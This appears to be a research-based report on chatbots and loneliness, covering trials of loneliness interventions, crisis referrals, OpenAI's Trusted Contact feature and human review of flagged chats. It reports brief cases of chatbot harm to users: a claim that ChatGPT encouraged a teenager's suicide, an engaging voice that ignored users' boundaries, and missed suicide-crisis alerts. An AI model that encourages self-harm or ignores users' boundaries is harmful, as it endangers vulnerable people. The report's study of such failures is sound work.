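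Closing a chatbot to minors works only if the age check identifies them. The ChatGPT test shows that a child who registers as an adult can go undetected for at least a week, and closure gives children a stronger reason to register that way. Those who succeed will get a product meant for adults, so they may be worse off than they would be with a teen version. Closure also takes the companion away from teenagers who depended on it.

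Others may switch to another chatbot. Character.AI can see that its teenage users have left, but not whether they are with friends or talking to a different chatbot. ChatGPT is a likely destination, since children in the United States mention it far more often than any other consumer chatbot, and it still talks to them rather like a friend. Teenagers might be better off if they move from a romantic character to an assistant that refuses romance, but not if they move to an obscure app with no age check.

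Researchers could estimate how the closure affected loneliness, time with friends and the use of other apps by comparing large numbers of users just under 18, who lost access, with users who had just turned 18 and kept it. The two groups are otherwise much alike. The results would apply best to 17-year-olds, who have less of their adolescence left to protect than 13-year-olds do.

### Whether users end up better off

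The four-week trial of 981 people by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI measured both what the chatbot wrote and how its users were doing. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. Fang and colleagues assigned conversation topics and randomly gave each person one of three versions of ChatGPT. One version used text and two used voice. The researchers instructed one voice version to be professional and neutral, and the other to be emotionally engaging, with a more expressive tone.

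These choices affected how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Part of the gap between text and voice may be because speaking and listening take longer than reading. Open-ended conversations averaged about six minutes, and those on assigned topics about five.

The effects on people's lives were much smaller. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT and found that people who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. The difference in loneliness was at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who had open-ended ones.

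Even these small differences are doubtful, because the version people received influenced how long they talked. Six minutes a day was typical for people using the engaging voice, but people who typed for that long were keener than most. Comparing the two groups as if they were alike loses some of the benefit of random assignment. In the later version of the paper, the differences between conversation types were no longer significant.

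How much people used the chatbot was a better predictor of outcomes than its design. People who talked to it for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and had more signs of compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The link was strongest for dependence. Among heavier users, the apparent advantages of voice disappeared. Those with the neutral voice socialised less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those with text, so a neutral manner is evidently not enough to protect people who talk for a long time.

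Participants largely chose how long to talk, so the trial does not prove that a time limit would help. They averaged just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28, so a break reminder that appears after half an hour would hardly ever have reached them. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot for comparison, and the researchers say holidays or the season could explain the changes.

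Judging safeguards by a chatbot's replies alone can be misleading. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for helpful and harmful behaviour in the chatbot's messages, and on most counts the text version looked best. About 23% of its messages reminded users of the value of human connection and 15% suggested social activities, more than in either voice version. It ignored users' boundaries in only 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the engaging voice. Yet its users were, if anything, slightly lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month.

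The difference was too small and the adjustment for time too questionable to show that supportive replies do harm. People also disclosed more about themselves in text, which may have led to both the supportive replies and the dependence. But if encouraging people to see their friends had a large effect within a month, some sign of it should have appeared here.

Whenever a company introduces a safeguard, it could test whether the safeguard changes anything in users' lives outside the app. OpenAI introduced the features of ChatGPT for Teens gradually, so for some weeks similar teenagers had different versions. If it had chosen at random who got the new version first, and had asked both groups about their friendships as well as grading their chats, it could have found out.

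## How social and clinical interventions work and what they change

Trials of social interventions usually measure whether people end up less lonely, which chatbot companies rarely measure. Researchers have run such trials for decades, and many finished before ChatGPT existed. They are therefore better evidence on whether interventions reduce loneliness in general than on whether they would help someone who spends every evening with a chatbot.

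### What the interventions try to change

Masi, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Reduce Loneliness*, sorted programmes by what they try to change. Some give people more chances to meet. Others provide support from a particular person, such as a volunteer who rings every week. Some teach social skills, such as how to take a compliment or sit through a silence. The rest try to change habits of thought that keep people lonely.

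A programme can create chances for people to meet without mentioning loneliness. Masi and colleagues describe one that offered blood pressure checks in the lobbies of hotels where older people lived in single rooms. Many residents stayed in their rooms because of disability or fear of crime. The checks gave them a reason to come downstairs, and over time the residents discovered shared interests. Parks, libraries and choirs work in much the same way.

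Befriending schemes and phone calls provide company directly, so they can help someone who cannot go out. But the support may end when the volunteer leaves.

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) starts from the observation that lonely people are quick to notice rejection. A woman whose neighbour walks past without a word may conclude that he dislikes her and greet him coldly the next day, which gives him a reason to avoid her. In therapy, she would look for other explanations, such as that he was late for work, and test them by saying hello. *Investigating the effectiveness of interventions intended to reduce loneliness using psychological strategies* (Birken, Ikhtabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways CBT might reduce loneliness: changing such interpretations, getting people to socialise more, and teaching them to cope in ways that break the pattern.

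Masi and colleagues suggest that extra contact and support may do more for isolation than for loneliness, because loneliness depends more on the quality of people's relationships than on how many they have. A man who knows nobody in his new city may only need somewhere to meet people. But a student who is convinced his flatmates despise him already has people to meet, and another invitation may not help.

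### How much they reduce loneliness

Masi and colleagues found that studies without random assignment reported larger benefits than randomised trials did, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit would have happened anyway. In the 20 randomised trials, programmes reduced loneliness by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. At that size, about 58% of people in a programme would end up less lonely than the average person outside it, compared with 50% if the programme had no effect. Programmes that addressed habits of thought reduced loneliness the most.

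The newest large meta-analysis, *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (*American Psychologist*, 2025), is more encouraging. It pooled 280 studies, including 122 randomised trials in which interventions reduced loneliness by an average of 0.50 SD. With an effect of that size, about 69% of participants would end up less lonely than the average person outside the programme. By comparison, giving up AI assistants for two weeks reduced loneliness by about 0.10 SD, though in a very different group of people.

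*The Best Interventions for Reducing Loneliness* gives that meta-analysis's results for each type of programme. The table compares them with the results of Blodgett (2025) in *What works to reduce loneliness*, which covers 95 studies and uses slightly different categories.

| Type of programme | Example | Effect in the 280-study meta-analysis (SD) | Effect in Blodgett (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | CBT, mindfulness | −0.59 | −0.79 |
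| More chances to meet | Community groups, choirs | −0.46 | −0.50 |
| Social and emotional skills | Role-play, practice at conversation | −0.42 | – |
| Support from a person | Befriending, mentoring | −0.32 | −0.34 |

In both analyses, psychological programmes had the largest effect and support from a person the smallest. However, the analyses compare results from different trials, whose participants may have differed in age, health or willingness to have therapy. The type of programme may also matter less than whether people attend it together. In the larger meta-analysis, group programmes reduced loneliness by 0.59 SD and individual ones by 0.31 SD, so some of the benefit credited to a therapist's methods might come from spending time with other people.

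There are good reasons to discount these averages. The larger meta-analysis reports low or very low confidence in them. Participants rate their own loneliness knowing whether they received help, which could bias their answers. Birken and colleagues found an average effect of −0.46 SD for CBT, but judged all 22 trials they reviewed to have at least some risk of bias.

Unpublished studies may be a bigger problem. *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge* (Zeas-Sigüenza, Voldstad and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 randomised trials and found that programmes reduced loneliness by an average of 0.65 standard deviations (SD). The average fell to 0.46 SD without one trial of reminiscence therapy in rural China, which had reported an implausibly large effect of 8.81 SD. Small trials also tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.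 When the researchers estimated the results of those missing trials and added them to the full set, the average effect shrank to 0.14 SD, which could be due to chance. Such corrections are rough, especially when the trials differ as much as these did, but the average benefit is probably smaller than half an SD.

Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues also found that programmes worked better in trials whose participants were lonelier at the start. The effect was about 0.4 SD larger for every ten points of extra initial loneliness on the UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80. People with very high scores tend to score lower the next time even without treatment, but most of that fall should also have occurred in the comparison groups. Only three of the 25 trials they reviewed required a minimum level of loneliness, so many programmes may look weak because they enrolled people who weren't very lonely to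 begin with.

### Phone calls from a stranger

Some effective help is simple. Kahlon, Aksan and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls on Loneliness*, randomly assigned 240 clients of a meal delivery charity in Texas to four weeks of phone calls or no calls. Participants were 69 on average, more than half lived alone, and all had a chronic illness. The 16 callers were aged 17 to 23 and had about an hour's training in how to talk to them. Their main instruction was to learn about each participant by asking about whatever they brought up.

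Callers aimed to keep calls under ten minutes, though some ran longer. They rang everyone on five days in the first week. Participants then chose how many calls to get each week, from two to five, and most chose five. On the three-item UCLA scale, which runs from 3 to 9, loneliness fell from 6.5 to 5.2 among those who got calls and from 6.5 to 6.3 among those who did not, a difference of 0.48 SD. Depression and anxiety also improved.

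The calls reduced loneliness but not isolation. Scores on the Lubben scale, which counts contact with relatives and friends, showed no reliable change, and Kahlon and colleagues had not expected any. On a second loneliness scale, the De Jong, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Kahlon and colleagues suggest that the calls changed how people felt, which the UCLA scale emphasises, more than how they thought about their relationships.

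The trial took place in the summer of 2020, when the pandemic had cut many participants off from their usual company, and the comparison group had no contact with the researchers for a month. Both probably made the calls look more effective than they would in an ordinary year. *Interventions to reduce involuntary loneliness*, from Sweden's health technology assessment agency (SBU), summarises a review in which six telephone programmes had an average effect of only −0.20 SD, which could be due to chance. Three programmes that used video calls did better, at −0.54 SD. A later Spanish trial, *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program*, again found a clear benefit when nursing students rang older people. Phone calls can work, but perhaps only when callers ring often and listen well.

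### Group programmes for lonely young people

Groups 4 Health is a better guide to helping young people. The programme tries to build a sense of belonging to groups instead of building one friendship at a time. Five to eight people meet for five sessions of 75 minutes. They learn why belonging matters for health, map the groups they belong to, and plan how to get more from those groups and then how to join new ones. A month later they meet again to see how the plans went.

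*Groups 4 Health versus cognitive–behavioural therapy for depression and loneliness* (Cruwys, Haslam and colleagues, 2021) compared the Groups 4 Health programme with group CBT among 174 Australians aged 15 to 25 who were lonely and in low mood. Trainee psychologists ran both treatments. Clinic staff steered people who would otherwise have joined a waiting list towards the trial.

Loneliness fell by 0.91 SD by the end of Groups 4 Health, and 12 months after the start it was 1.07 SD below its original level. With CBT, it fell by 0.89 SD. The difference between the two groups' loneliness scores at 12 months could be due to chance, although loneliness kept falling for longer in the Groups 4 Health group. Cruwys and two of her co-authors developed Groups 4 Health, but she analysed the results without knowing which group was which.

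Cruwys and colleagues contrast the fall of 1.07 SD with the average of 0.19 that Masi and colleagues found in randomised trials. The comparison favours Groups 4 Health because the 1.07 includes any improvement that would have happened without treatment. Everyone in the Australian trial got one therapy or the other, whereas the 0.19 is the difference between people who had help and people who did not.

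An earlier trial of the same programme gives a fairer estimate. In *A randomised feasibility trial comparing group and individual format GROUPS FOR HEALTH*, loneliness among isolated, depressed adults fell by 1.04 SD in those who took part and by 0.33 SD in those who had their usual care. On those figures, about a third of the improvement would have happened without the programme. The remaining 0.7 SD is a large effect for five meetings.

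The evidence of lasting benefit is unusually good for Groups 4 Health, whose gains lasted at least a year. In the 280-study meta-analysis, effects one to six months after a programme ended were similar to those at the end, but only 72 of the studies included a follow-up in that period. Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues found no reliable effect at follow-up, but their estimate came from only eight comparisons and was too imprecise to distinguish a large lasting benefit from none. Kahlon and colleagues measured loneliness only once after the calls began, about a month later, so nobody knows how participants felt after the calls ended.

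### Social prescribing

Social prescribing combines several of these approaches. The health worker usually refers the patient to a link worker, who asks what matters to them and helps them find an activity, such as a gardening group. This could help people who would never look for a loneliness programme, but it depends on an activity being available and the patient going to it.

Health services have adopted social prescribing faster than researchers have tested it. *Caring for the lonely*, a 2026 paper, makes an ethical case for the practice but acknowledges that no robust randomised trial has measured its effect on loneliness. Kisa and Kisa (2026), in *Models, implementation, and reported outcomes of social prescribing interventions*, call the evidence "fragmented". *A controlled evaluation of social prescribing on loneliness for adults in Queensland* compared social prescribing with a doctor's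 ordinary care in 114 people over eight weeks. Loneliness improved more with social prescribing on one measure, but there was no reliable difference on another. The researchers did not assign people at random, so those who got social prescribing may have been more willing to take part in activities.

Two randomised trials have tested something close to it. *Assessing a facilitated social network intervention for health outcomes* (Band, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes the Project about Loneliness and Social Networks (PALS), in which 469 English adults at risk of loneliness or isolation either continued with their usual support or met a trained facilitator. The facilitator helped them map the people and places in their lives, asked what they enjoyed, and gave them details of suitable activities nearby. The programme cost about £53 a person and, after six months, had made no meaningful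 difference to mental health, loneliness or isolation.

Participants liked the idea but did not take up more activities. Some areas had little on offer, transport was difficult, and many people could not afford to join in. More than half lived in households with an income below £15,600 a year. Some said they would have gone if someone had come with them the first few times. The pandemic also closed many activities during the trial, and about a quarter of participants did not answer the final questionnaire. The trial is therefore weak evidence against social prescribing when clubs are open, though it supports fairly strongly the conclusion that people need more than a list of clubs.

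*Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain* (Papon, Jahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in Barcelona with 320 adults from poorer districts. One group had an interview about local outdoor activities. The other joined a programme called Friends in Nature, which began with a longer interview and continued with nine weekly two-hour outings.

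About 19% of people who had only the short interview became noticeably less lonely within three months. Papon and colleagues estimate that Friends in Nature raised the chance by about a third, to 25%. But the chance could plausibly be anywhere from 16% lower than with the interview alone to more than twice as high. The outings may have helped, but the trial was too small to tell. The trial also doesn't show how either option compares with no help, because the comparison group got some help too.

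### National strategies

A national strategy can provide what the facilitators in PALS could not, such as a bus to a gardening group. The United Kingdom appointed a minister for loneliness in 2018 and published a strategy that promised to expand social prescribing in England. Japan appointed a minister in 2021, and its law on loneliness and isolation took effect in 2024. South Korea has a law to prevent "lonely deaths", in which isolated people die and nobody notices for some time. National policies like these can pay for services, direct local authorities to look for isolated people, and make it less embarrassing to ask for help.

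The effect of interventions on loneliness across a country is much harder to test than the effect of a single programme. A government cannot randomly assign half its population to a national policy, such as appointing a minister for loneliness, and loneliness also changes with unemployment, housing and epidemics. *Loneliness interventions across the life-course*, which Musella, Blodgett and Harkness wrote for the UK government, reviews evidence on individual programmes. It can help a minister choose what to fund, but a country that funded every effective programme could still make people lonelier through other decisions, such as closing libraries.

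Researchers have mostly studied ways to change people rather than places. Only two of the 25 trials that Zeas-Sigüenza and colleagues reviewed tested changes to participants' surroundings. Governments could learn more by randomly choosing some towns to get new bus routes or community centres a year before others, and surveying residents in both groups.

### Texting a person or a chatbot

Hardly any trials have compared a social intervention directly with a chatbot. The best is a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025). The researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited 296 first-semester university students, because people who have just left home often lose touch with old friends before they make new ones.

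The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks on Discord, a messaging app. Some texted another first-year student, chosen at random. Some texted Sam, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence about their day. Students in the texting groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day, but Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they exchanged eight to ten. Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the experiment and on day 15.

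| | Texted a student | Texted Sam | Wrote a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness after two weeks | Fell | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Negative mood compared with journal writers | Lower | Lower | – |
| Contact or habit afterwards | Most likely to continue | Less likely to continue | Least likely to continue |

UBC's account of the research, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students responded with more empathy to a person than to Sam, which fits Li's view that support has to go both ways.

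Kahlon's phone calls make this explanation less certain. The students called to listen, and nobody asked the older people in Texas to support them, yet the older people became less lonely. But the students had also set out to learn from them, so the older people may have given something back by holding the students' interest.

A few minutes of texting a day may also have helped partly because a fellow student can become a friend, who might suggest lunch or mention a study group. About a third of the students who texted a person swapped contact details at the end. In the following week, when everyone could keep using Discord, the share who kept messaging their human partner was more than double the share who kept messaging Sam, according to Metko.

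Students in the human pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, so some of the benefit may have come from seeing each other's faces. Most students were also not very lonely at the start, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some older adults. Still, the experiment shows that a university could help its new students more by pairing them up than by giving them a supportive chatbot, at least over two weeks. Pairing also helps two students at a time and doesn't require a therapist.

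### Whether these programmes reach heavy chatbot users

Many of the people researchers and regulators worry about are teenagers or young adults who use chatbots heavily. Trial participants are often much older. Their average age was 69 in the Texas trial and 61 in Barcelona, and the median in PALS was 65. Cruwys and colleagues point out that most research on loneliness programmes has involved older people, even though loneliness is more common among young people.

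The programmes may work regardless of age. The 280-study meta-analysis found no reliable difference between age groups, and Groups 4 Health helped people as young as 15. But young people may never hear about a programme, because social prescribing usually starts at a doctor's surgery, where they are less likely to go for this kind of help. *INcreasing Adolescent social and Community supporT (INACT)* is a plan to start it in schools instead. Link workers will meet lonely pupils for 6 to 12 sessions over eight weeks, in a pilot trial with about 78 pupils at 12 English schools. In the United States, *Addressing loneliness in emerging adults in primary care* tested online CBT and social prescribing groups with lonely patients aged 18 to 25, but was too small to show which worked better.

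Suggestions from an app may not be enough to get young people to socialise. *Social connection interventions and depression in young adults* reviews several programmes for students, including Nod, an app that suggests small "social challenges". Students completed very few of them, and the app had no overall effect on their social connection. In-person programmes in the same review did better. One of them, the Connection Project, increased students' sense of belonging, with slightly larger gains among those who attended more sessions.

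None of the trials described here recruited people because they used chatbots heavily. Kahlon and Cruwys finished recruiting before ChatGPT came out, and Li's team recruited students because they were new to university. The results might still apply to heavy users, particularly those who turned to a chatbot because they expect people to reject them, since CBT addresses that expectation. But someone who already gets comfort from a chatbot may be less willing to meet seven strangers in person, and more likely to stop going after an awkward first session. A programme could also reduce loneliness without changing chatbot use. To find out, researchers would have to enrol lonely heavy users in a programme such as Groups 4 Health and measure both their loneliness and the time they spend with chatbots.

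### An illustration of reach and effect

A product safeguard may do very little for each person but apply to everyone, whereas a good programme may do a lot for a few. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose drew a similar distinction in 1985 between shifting a whole population's risk slightly and treating the people at highest risk. One can compare the two with a simple sum:

population effect = reach × effect

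Reach is the share of a population that gets the help, and effect is the average benefit to those who get it. The figures that follow are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and the developer changes its default behaviour for all of them, which reduces their loneliness by 0.01 SD on average. Meanwhile, a group programme takes 10,000 people from the loneliest 5% of users (50,000 people) and reduces participants' loneliness by 0.40 SD.

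| Population and measure | Reach | Effect on those reached (SD) | Population effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, default change | 100% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| All users, group programme | 1% | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Loneliest 5%, default change | 100% | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Loneliest 5%, group programme | 20% | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The default change does two and a half times as much good as the programme across all users, but among the loneliest, the programme does eight times as much good as the default change. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the priority is to lower average loneliness or to help people in serious distress.

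The programme's advantage among the loneliest depends on finding them. If it gave out its 10,000 places at random, only about 500 would go to the loneliest 5%, and its effect on that group would fall to 0.004 SD, which is smaller than the default change's effect. To match the default change, it would have to give them at least 1,250 places. The advantage is less sensitive to how well the programme works. If the loneliest got all the places, the programme would reduce their loneliness by 0.038 SD even with the effect of 0.19 SD that Masi and colleagues found.

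Programmes also lose people before they enrol. The Texas charity referred 510 clients, but Kahlon and colleagues contacted only 296 and enrolled 240. Reach therefore has to mean the number of people who take part. A larger programme seems feasible. Each caller in Texas looked after seven or eight people on average, so about 110 callers could reach 10,000 people in a year of month-long rounds. Each caller received $200 per round, so stipends would come to about $27 for each person called, before the cost of staff to recruit and support the callers.

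The weakest assumption is that the default change does any good. When Kirk and colleagues gave people warmer or colder chatbots for a month, loneliness did not measurably differ between the groups. If the change has no effect, extending it to more people won't help. An ordinary trial could not detect an effect as small as 0.01 SD, which would require about 157,000 people in each group. Only a large developer could run a trial of that size.

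A default change could also affect the loneliest users differently. Some researchers fear that reminding isolated people that a chatbot is not human could make them feel worse. If it does, the figure of 0.01 for the loneliest should be negative, even if the average user benefits. The sum covers only loneliness, so it leaves out any harm that a safeguard prevents in a crisis.

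## Whether a chatbot can pass its users on to other people

Many product safeguards end with the chatbot telling the user to contact a friend, a helpline or a clinician. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, ChatGPT refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. The developer controls whether the number appears, but it only helps if the user calls and someone answers.

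Such advice therefore works best for people who already have others to turn to. A man who opened the app because he had nobody to talk to can't follow the advice to "talk to someone you trust." Professional help is also scarce. Grohol cites a national study in which only 18.5% of US psychiatrists could see new patients, with a median wait of 67 days for an appointment in person. People can usually reach a helpline the same night, but it won't give them ongoing company.

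### How many people follow the advice

There appear to be no published figures on how many people ring a helpline after a chatbot gives them its number. A developer could count taps on the link, and a helpline could ask callers how they found it. Neither count would include people who turned to someone they know, such as a flatmate, instead of ringing.

Counting a chatbot's referrals does not show whether users got help. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI. PolitiFact reports that, in a court filing, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A lawyer for the family replied that ChatGPT had also encouraged him to end his life. Even if OpenAI's count is right, the repeated referrals suggest that the earlier ones had not got him the help he needed.

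Some people have heard the advice to seek human help and don't want to take it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. One respondent complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead of calling. Of all respondents, 16% said they simply went to sleep after the conversation. The researchers count this as a partial success because the immediate danger had eased, though they would have preferred a step towards help. Respondents were willing to accept help but overwhelmingly wary of the human services on offer. People who choose a chatbot in a crisis may be warier of those services than most people are.

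A chatbot might do better by asking what is stopping someone from getting help. A man who says he can't afford therapy needs a free service, while a woman who fears that a helpline will send the police needs to know when it would. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) sets out a test in which the user refuses outside help up to ten times and then changes the subject. The researchers count how many refusals it takes before the chatbot stops recommending help, and record whether it asks about the user's reasons. The second measure is needed because a chatbot could score well on the first by repeating the same phone number.

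Advice to spend more time with other people often fails in calmer moments too, as it did for students using the Nod app and for lonely adults in the PALS trial.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI has built one feature that contacts another person directly. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the feature, which is optional and for adults. A user names one other adult, such as a friend, relative or caregiver, in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can name someone else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

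Suppose a woman has named her brother as the person to notify, and she later writes something that OpenAI's automated systems flag as a serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify him, encourages her to contact him herself and suggests how to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, her brother gets a short email, text message or app notification. It says, without quoting her, that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks him to check on her and links to expert guidance on how to talk to her.

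Warning the user may be as valuable as notifying her contact. The warning gives her a reason to call her brother before the company contacts him, and the suggested opening lines help her start the call, which may be the hardest part. But it also gives someone who dreads the call a chance to remove the contact.

The service can fail at any of several stages, so the share of people in danger whom it reaches is a product:

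share reached = enrolled × flagged × confirmed by reviewers × contact responds in time

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of people in danger have enrolled, the software flags 80% of those, reviewers confirm 90% of the flagged cases and 60% of contacts respond in time. The service would then reach about 4% of people in danger. Perfect detection would raise that to about 5%, and doubling enrolment to nearly 9%. Detection does need work. Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's tool for medical questions, missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*. But on these assumptions, OpenAI would reach more people in danger by persuading more users to enrol.

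People with no one to name cannot sign up. By 2021, 12% of US adults had no close friends. Some of them could name a sibling or a carer, but those who could not are among the most isolated and the most likely to have ChatGPT as their only confidant. A befriending scheme could provide a volunteer who agrees to be the contact, but the volunteer would need to be reachable at night and trained for such a call, which is far more than most schemes ask of people who volunteered for a weekly chat.

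Other users have someone to name but don't want that person to know about their suicidal thoughts. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided such thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died before Trusted Contact existed. People who are hiding suicidal thoughts have a reason not to enrol, so OpenAI's best chance of enrolling them is to invite them when they are well.

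### The limits of human review

Human review protects users and their contacts from false alarms, but it takes time and staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI searching millions of ChatGPT messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing content. One former reviewer felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

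These delays suggest what could happen if Trusted Contact became popular, though they don't show that it misses its one-hour target, because reviewing alerts about enrolled users is a smaller job than checking everyone's messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users. If 1% of them had enrolled and each case took ten minutes to review, OpenAI would need 2,500 hours of review a week, or about 63 full-time staff. At 20% enrolment, it would need about 1,250 staff. It might flag fewer cases, but false alarms would add to the total, and staff would have to work through the night. Trusted Contact may therefore slow down as more people enrol, unless OpenAI hires many more reviewers.

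In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Even a quick review of flagged chats helps only if someone acts on it. Christian's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* relays a Wall Street Journal report about the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. An automated system had flagged the future attacker's chats, and employees had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police, but the leaders decided against it. That case concerned violence against others, and the company had to decide whether to involve the police without the user's consent. With Trusted Contact, the user makes much of that decision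 in advance.

### Chatbots meant to lead back to people

Outside a crisis, a developer could try to make chatbot companionship lead to more human contact. Linthicum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, argue that companions should be a place to practise human connection, not a replacement for it. Their report, published by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center in September, came out of a workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, which makes Claude. Staff from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI attended, along with academics and campaigners. The report treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so its advice applies to general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps.

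Practice is an appealing aim because companies and their critics can both accept it, but it also makes it easy for a company to describe any amount of use as beneficial. A shy man who rehearses asking a colleague to lunch has practised only if he later asks her. If he rehearses every night for a year without asking her, the chatbot has become a substitute, however encouraging it is. A developer that takes the aim seriously would need to find out what users do after they rehearse. Linthicum and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time, and for companies to work with academics, who lack the companies' data but are more independent.

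*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes a series of screens for people whose relationship with a companion chatbot is ending. The app shows users their past successes in relationships to build confidence, then encourages them to reconnect with someone they know and offers a specific way to do so. The final screen prompts them to act instead of reflecting further. This is more promising than a general suggestion to see friends, but it is only a design, and it depends on the user having someone to reconnect with.

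The nearest thing to a trial of a chatbot built to connect people involved people who were already close. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that joins a conversation between two loved ones and guides them through shared memories. In a study of 48 people, the researchers compared it with a simpler chatbot that only prompted memories. Both improved people's mood and sense of closeness, but Remini improved them more. Its users also felt more in tune with their partners and found them more responsive.

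Some of the benefit shared by both chatbots probably came from the pairs spending time reminiscing, which they could have done without software. The study is stronger evidence that structured prompts improve a conversation like this than that they lead to more of them. Still, Remini avoids a weakness of most companion chatbots because it includes the other person from the start, so the user doesn't have to act on advice later.

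### Devices inside human services

A service can also supply the device and the people together. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which a team led by Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Participants were supposed to use the device for at least 30 minutes a day, by greeting it, playing games, hearing jokes, meditating or making calls. Over three months, their scores on the UCLA Loneliness Scale fell slightly, and fell more among people whose Echo had a screen for video calls.

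One participant, a man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment, video-called his niece while she was driving a combine harvester. He had not seen her for a long time. Calls like this may explain why the video devices did better, in which case the Echo worked partly as a telephone. But a screen also makes games and other features more enjoyable, and the difference could easily be due to chance in so small a group. Participants needed some support to get started, so contact with the researchers may also have helped.

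New York State's Office for the Aging has given older residents ElliQ, a tabletop robot that starts conversations on its own. The agency and the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, reported the large falls in loneliness that made the programme well known, and both have an interest in its success. The Echo study's modest result is easier to trust, partly because university researchers measured it. To find out what a robot adds, an agency could randomly assign some clients to receive the robot and others to receive a weekly call from the same staff.

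### Asking patients about chatbots

Clinicians can also ask patients whether they already confide in a chatbot, as Shelmerdine and Nour advise. The answer would often be yes, since Grohol cites research in which 48.7% of people who reported mental health concerns had used a language model for support or therapy.

Rottenberg had a therapist but told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. Grohol describes an experiment in which people disclosed more symptoms of depression and trauma to a computer agent than to a human interviewer, apparently because they did not fear its judgement. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from a therapist may hide the chats too, but "Do you ever talk to a chatbot about how you feel?" is easier to answer truthfully than a question about suicide. A patient who says yes might then agree to show the therapist a conversation.

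Grohol points out that the right help also depends on whether a patient uses AI to connect with other people or to avoid them. If a patient uses a chatbot to prepare for difficult conversations with her husband, the clinician can let her continue and ask how the conversations went. A patient who has stopped answering his friends' messages may need treatment for whatever makes his friends hard to face.

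### Privacy and protection

Most of these ways of referring users to other people require someone to learn what the user told the chatbot, and many users confide in a chatbot because they think nobody else will find out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast quoted by Dazed that such conversations should have the same legal protection as talks with a therapist, but don't. When OpenAI disclosed that it reviewed some chats and could report users to the police, many users were furious, according to Futurism. One worry was that lawyers who write about crimes could no longer count on confidentiality. Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, thought the policy was a predictable response to lawsuits and press criticism that blamed OpenAI for harm to unwell users.

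People who expect a stranger to read their messages may leave out their most dangerous thoughts or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors, and either would make them harder to help. Nobody knows how many would, and the risk has to be weighed against the lives that a timely call might save. Linthicum and colleagues report that participants in the Stanford workshop could not agree on when protecting adults becomes paternalism.

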